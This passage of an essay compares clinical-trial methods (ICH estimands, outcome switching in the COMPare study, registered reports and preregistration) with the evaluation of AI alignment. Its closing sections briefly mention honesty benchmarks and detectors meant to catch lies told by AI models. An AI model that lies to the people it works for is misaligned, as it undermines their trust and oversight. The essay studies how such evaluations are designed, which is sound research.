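ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events. The middle column above uses a *treatment policy* strategy, which takes the measurement whether or not the event happened. The right-hand column uses a *composite* strategy, which makes the event part of the outcome. A *hypothetical* strategy estimates what would have happened without the event, as in the question about a world with no rescue medication. The other two strategies are to use only the measurements from before the event, or to study only the kind of patient who would (or would not) experience it. Some strategies don't work for some events. For instance, a treatment policy strategy can't handle deaths in a trial of symptoms, because no one can measure a patient's symptoms after death.

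ICH wants researchers to work from the question to the data and then the analysis, much as in the Goal Question Metric method, because the question determines which data they need. If doctors stop following patients who take rescue medication, the invented trial's data can still give the 30-point result but can never give the 10-point one. ICH expects some going back and forth, since a team may find that no feasible trial would reliably answer its first question.

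The choice of question can matter just as much in real trials. *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* (Cro, Kahan and colleagues, 2022) describes a diabetes trial that compared weekly with daily insulin. The estimated difference in a measure of long-term blood sugar was 0.18 percentage points if the researchers assumed that everyone had kept to the treatment and taken nothing else, and half that, 0.09, if they made no such assumption. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that either regimen is better.

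### How often a trial's question is clear

Cro and colleagues reviewed 255 randomized trials that six leading medical journals published in 2020. Two statisticians checked each paper for the five attributes. No paper stated all five, though four tried to. The reviewers could work out the full question from the methods in 117 papers (46%). In the rest, the usual obstacle was intercurrent events, which occurred in 95% of the trials.

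One paper on an eczema drug included every patient in the analysis, but the researchers discarded all measurements taken after a patient stopped treatment or took rescue therapy. Their statistical model in effect filled the gaps with what would have happened if the patient had stayed on treatment without rescue therapy. They had answered a hypothetical question without stating it, and a reader would naturally assume that the result applied to ordinary practice, where some people stop treatment. Some hypothetical questions are also odd. In 19 of 24 trials with deaths, the analysis estimated the effect as if nobody had died.

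Most of these researchers broke no rules. Many had designed their trials before ICH adopted the guideline, and the reporting standards of the time did not require an estimand. The 46% may also be an overestimate, because doctors and patients would probably infer less than statisticians can. A later review, *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* (2026), found that the estimand was inferable in only 21% of trials that assign whole groups, such as hospitals, to a treatment. That review required extra details specific to such trials, so the lower figure doesn't mean that reporting has got worse.

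Researchers running clinical trials often name the metric years ahead but leave the question unclear. Alignment teams are more likely to have the opposite problem, announcing a broad question and choosing the metric later.

### Outcomes that appear and disappear

Even a clearly stated outcome doesn't prevent false positives if researchers can replace it unnoticed. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. A team that can choose among 12 independent outcomes has a 46% chance of finding at least one on which the drug appears to work. Outcomes in real trials overlap, which lowers this chance but normally leaves it well above 5%.

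To find out how common such *outcome switching* is, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they looked for the outcomes recorded before the trial began, in the protocol (the detailed plan) or, failing that, in the registry, and then searched the paper for each one. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change.

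The researchers had named 97 primary outcomes, the ones meant to decide whether the treatment works, and reported 76% of them as primary. In 13 trials, at least one primary outcome was missing or had become secondary. The papers included only 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. The researchers also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

These numbers are counts of departures from the plan, which are not always misleading. For example, leaving out a minor secondary outcome may be harmless. Goldacre and colleagues did not measure how often a switch made a treatment look better, but they cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of this question. In those studies, switching favored statistically significant results in half of the trials.

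The team then wrote to the journals about the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter, and only the *BMJ* formally corrected a trial's reported outcomes. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents. That comparison took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at both the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also said that papers had no room for every planned outcome, but the papers did include several unplanned ones. The *Annals* editors preferred to rely on protocols instead of registry entries, but none of the five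 *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial.

Goldacre and colleagues were a party to the dispute they describe, so their account of the editors' mistakes needs some caution. However, they published their coding of every outcome, and they know of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they recorded.

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that require authors to declare such changes. The trials' statements were early, specific and open to checking, which is more than most alignment projects can offer. But the journals' editors were unwilling to act when a paper didn't match its plan.

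### Papers accepted before the results exist

*Registered reports* give editors that role at the start. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting data, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers carry out the study properly. Two journals introduced the format in 2013, and by 2021 it had spread to 295. In ordinary *preregistration*, researchers only post a dated plan, and the journal decides whether to publish after seeing the results.

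Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Journals that reject negative results could produce this gap, and so could researchers who adjust their analyses until they get a positive result. But Chambers and Tzavella point out other possible causes. Researchers may use the format for riskier hypotheses because they know the journal will publish their study whatever the result. The format may also attract people who would have reported their results carefully anyway.

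Riskier hypotheses could explain a low figure for registered reports, but they can't explain the 96% for ordinary papers. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, studies with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect would support only 90% of those hypotheses. Many psychology studies have a much lower chance than that. Some of the excess may come from Scheel and colleagues counting partial support as positive. Selective reporting probably accounts for much of the rest.

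It is less clear that the written plan itself makes the difference. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left out registered reports and matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the unregistered ones. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and more often included an advance calculation of the sample size needed.

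The two studies don't quite justify concluding that negative results reach print mainly because a journal has promised to publish them, and that a plan alone does little. They counted results differently: Scheel and colleagues looked at one hypothesis per paper, while van den Akker and colleagues looked at many. Van den Akker and colleagues also had to treat their two groups differently, using the registered hypotheses for the preregistered group and nearly every reported test for the other. And researchers choose whether to preregister, so the groups may have differed from the start.

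With better matching, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) again found fewer supported hypotheses in registered reports than in ordinary papers. It paired each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers. O’Mahony could find no hypothesis in about 29% of the ordinary papers and 18% of the registered reports. The thesis does not establish why, but early review may push authors to say what they expect, or the format may appeal to authors who already know.

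### Plans for testing a weak theory

Some critics think focusing on plans misses the main problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues argue that how much we can learn from a test depends on how well the statistical model represents the theory being tested. If the model represents the theory poorly, a stricter procedure will not fix that. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will help researchers think of better theories.

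A team testing the invented coding agent could register report accuracy as its measure of candor, fix the 1,000 tasks and the analysis code, and report exactly what it promised, yet still be measuring programming skill rather than candor. Requiring an estimand would help a little more, because the team would have to describe the quantity it wants before choosing how to calculate it, but it could still precisely describe the wrong quantity. Drug companies discuss their estimands with regulators, who can object that a question has no clinical interest.

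Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration* makes the related argument that researchers first need to explore many candidate explanations. An explanation that fits toy problems in the laboratory may not extend to more complex situations, much like a calculator that can multiply 2 by 50 but not 86 by 27. Registering a test on the toy problem would not reveal that limit.

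Others fear that plans will prevent discoveries, and that Fleming would have overlooked penicillin if he had preregistered his study. Gelman (2024), in *Preregistration is a floor, not a ceiling*, answers that a plan lists what researchers will do and doesn't forbid them to do more. Fleming could have followed his plan and kept looking at his bacterial cultures. Some evidence supports Gelman. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers, and considered the registered reports much more rigorous and no less novel or creative. But they rated only finished papers, so the study doesn't measure how many ideas people dropped because they were too hard to plan.

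### When a change is justified

Planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones, as the *Annals* editors told Goldacre's team. They said that specifying outcomes in advance is important, but "it is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre's team replied that nobody was asking for worship. CONSORT allows researchers to change an outcome after a trial has begun if they report the change and explain why.

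Suppose that halfway through the invented trial, a shortage leaves half of the hospitals without rescue medication. The planned count of all recoveries now combines patients who could get rescue medication with patients who couldn't, so it no longer answers the trial's original question. ICH warns that changing the estimand can damage a trial's credibility, but it accepts that unforeseen events happen and wants researchers to amend the protocol and explain how the change affects both the question and the calculation. They should also report whether they introduced each analysis before the trial, while it was still blinded, or after unblinding. Researchers who chose an analysis before anyone knew which patients had received the drug could not have chosen it because it made the drug look better.

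Lakens (2024) argues in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* that deviating from a preregistered plan can make a test less or more severe. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. For example, correcting an error in the planned analysis may make the conclusion more trustworthy than following the plan would.

According to *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting deviations, psychologists rarely follow their preregistered plans perfectly, and they either fail to report most of their deviations or report them unsystematically. *Multi-Stage Registration* (2025) describes a hypothetical researcher who discloses every change but still cannot prove that he made them before seeing the results. It proposes that researchers register again at each stage of a study. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration, Severity, & Deviations*, doubts that a plan makes it easier to judge how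 severe a test is once researchers are allowed to depart from it.

A team can avoid much of this difficulty by reporting both versions. Van den Akker and colleagues departed from their plan by excluding hypotheses that predicted no effect, but they also reported the result with those hypotheses included, which was almost identical. Goldacre and colleagues disclosed that they had added two outcomes to their study. If the company in the invented trial reported both 10 and 30 points and identified which one it had planned to report, readers wouldn't have to trust its account of its motives.

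### Where the comparison with alignment breaks down

Alignment researchers could adopt the estimand fairly easily, since their evaluations have something like intercurrent events, such as a model refusing to answer, a run crashing, or a user stepping in. An estimand for honesty would have to specify how to treat cases where a model has no consistent belief. On the MASK benchmark, that choice reversed the order of two models.

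Registration dates would be harder to adopt in alignment research. A clinical trial needs patients and often takes years, so if it was registered before the first patient enrolled, the researchers had no results yet. An alignment researcher can run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and register the plan that evening. The date would show that the plan came before the results only if the researcher could not have run the test earlier, for instance because someone else held the test questions or the model did not yet exist.

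The strictest rules also apply late in a drug's development. ICH focuses mainly on confirmatory trials, which test a treatment that researchers have already studied, and does not require an estimand for every exploratory objective. The closest counterpart in AI is probably a company's final safety evaluation before it releases a model. Applying the strictest rules to someone looking through a model's activations for the first time would go further than medicine does. The threat of rejection is also weaker in alignment research, because researchers can post their work online without persuading an editor or regulator.

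The largest difference is that a trial can measure what patients ultimately want, such as recovery or survival, while an alignment metric often stands in for the behavior of systems that nobody has built. Some trials also use substitutes, such as the blood-sugar measure in the diabetes trial, but doctors can follow patients for years to find out whether a better reading meant better health. An alignment team can state in advance that its detector should catch 90% of the lies told by today's models, and then report the result faithfully. Stating this in advance prevents the team from switching to an easier test, but it gives no assurance that the detector will work on a more capable model, which nobody can check yet.
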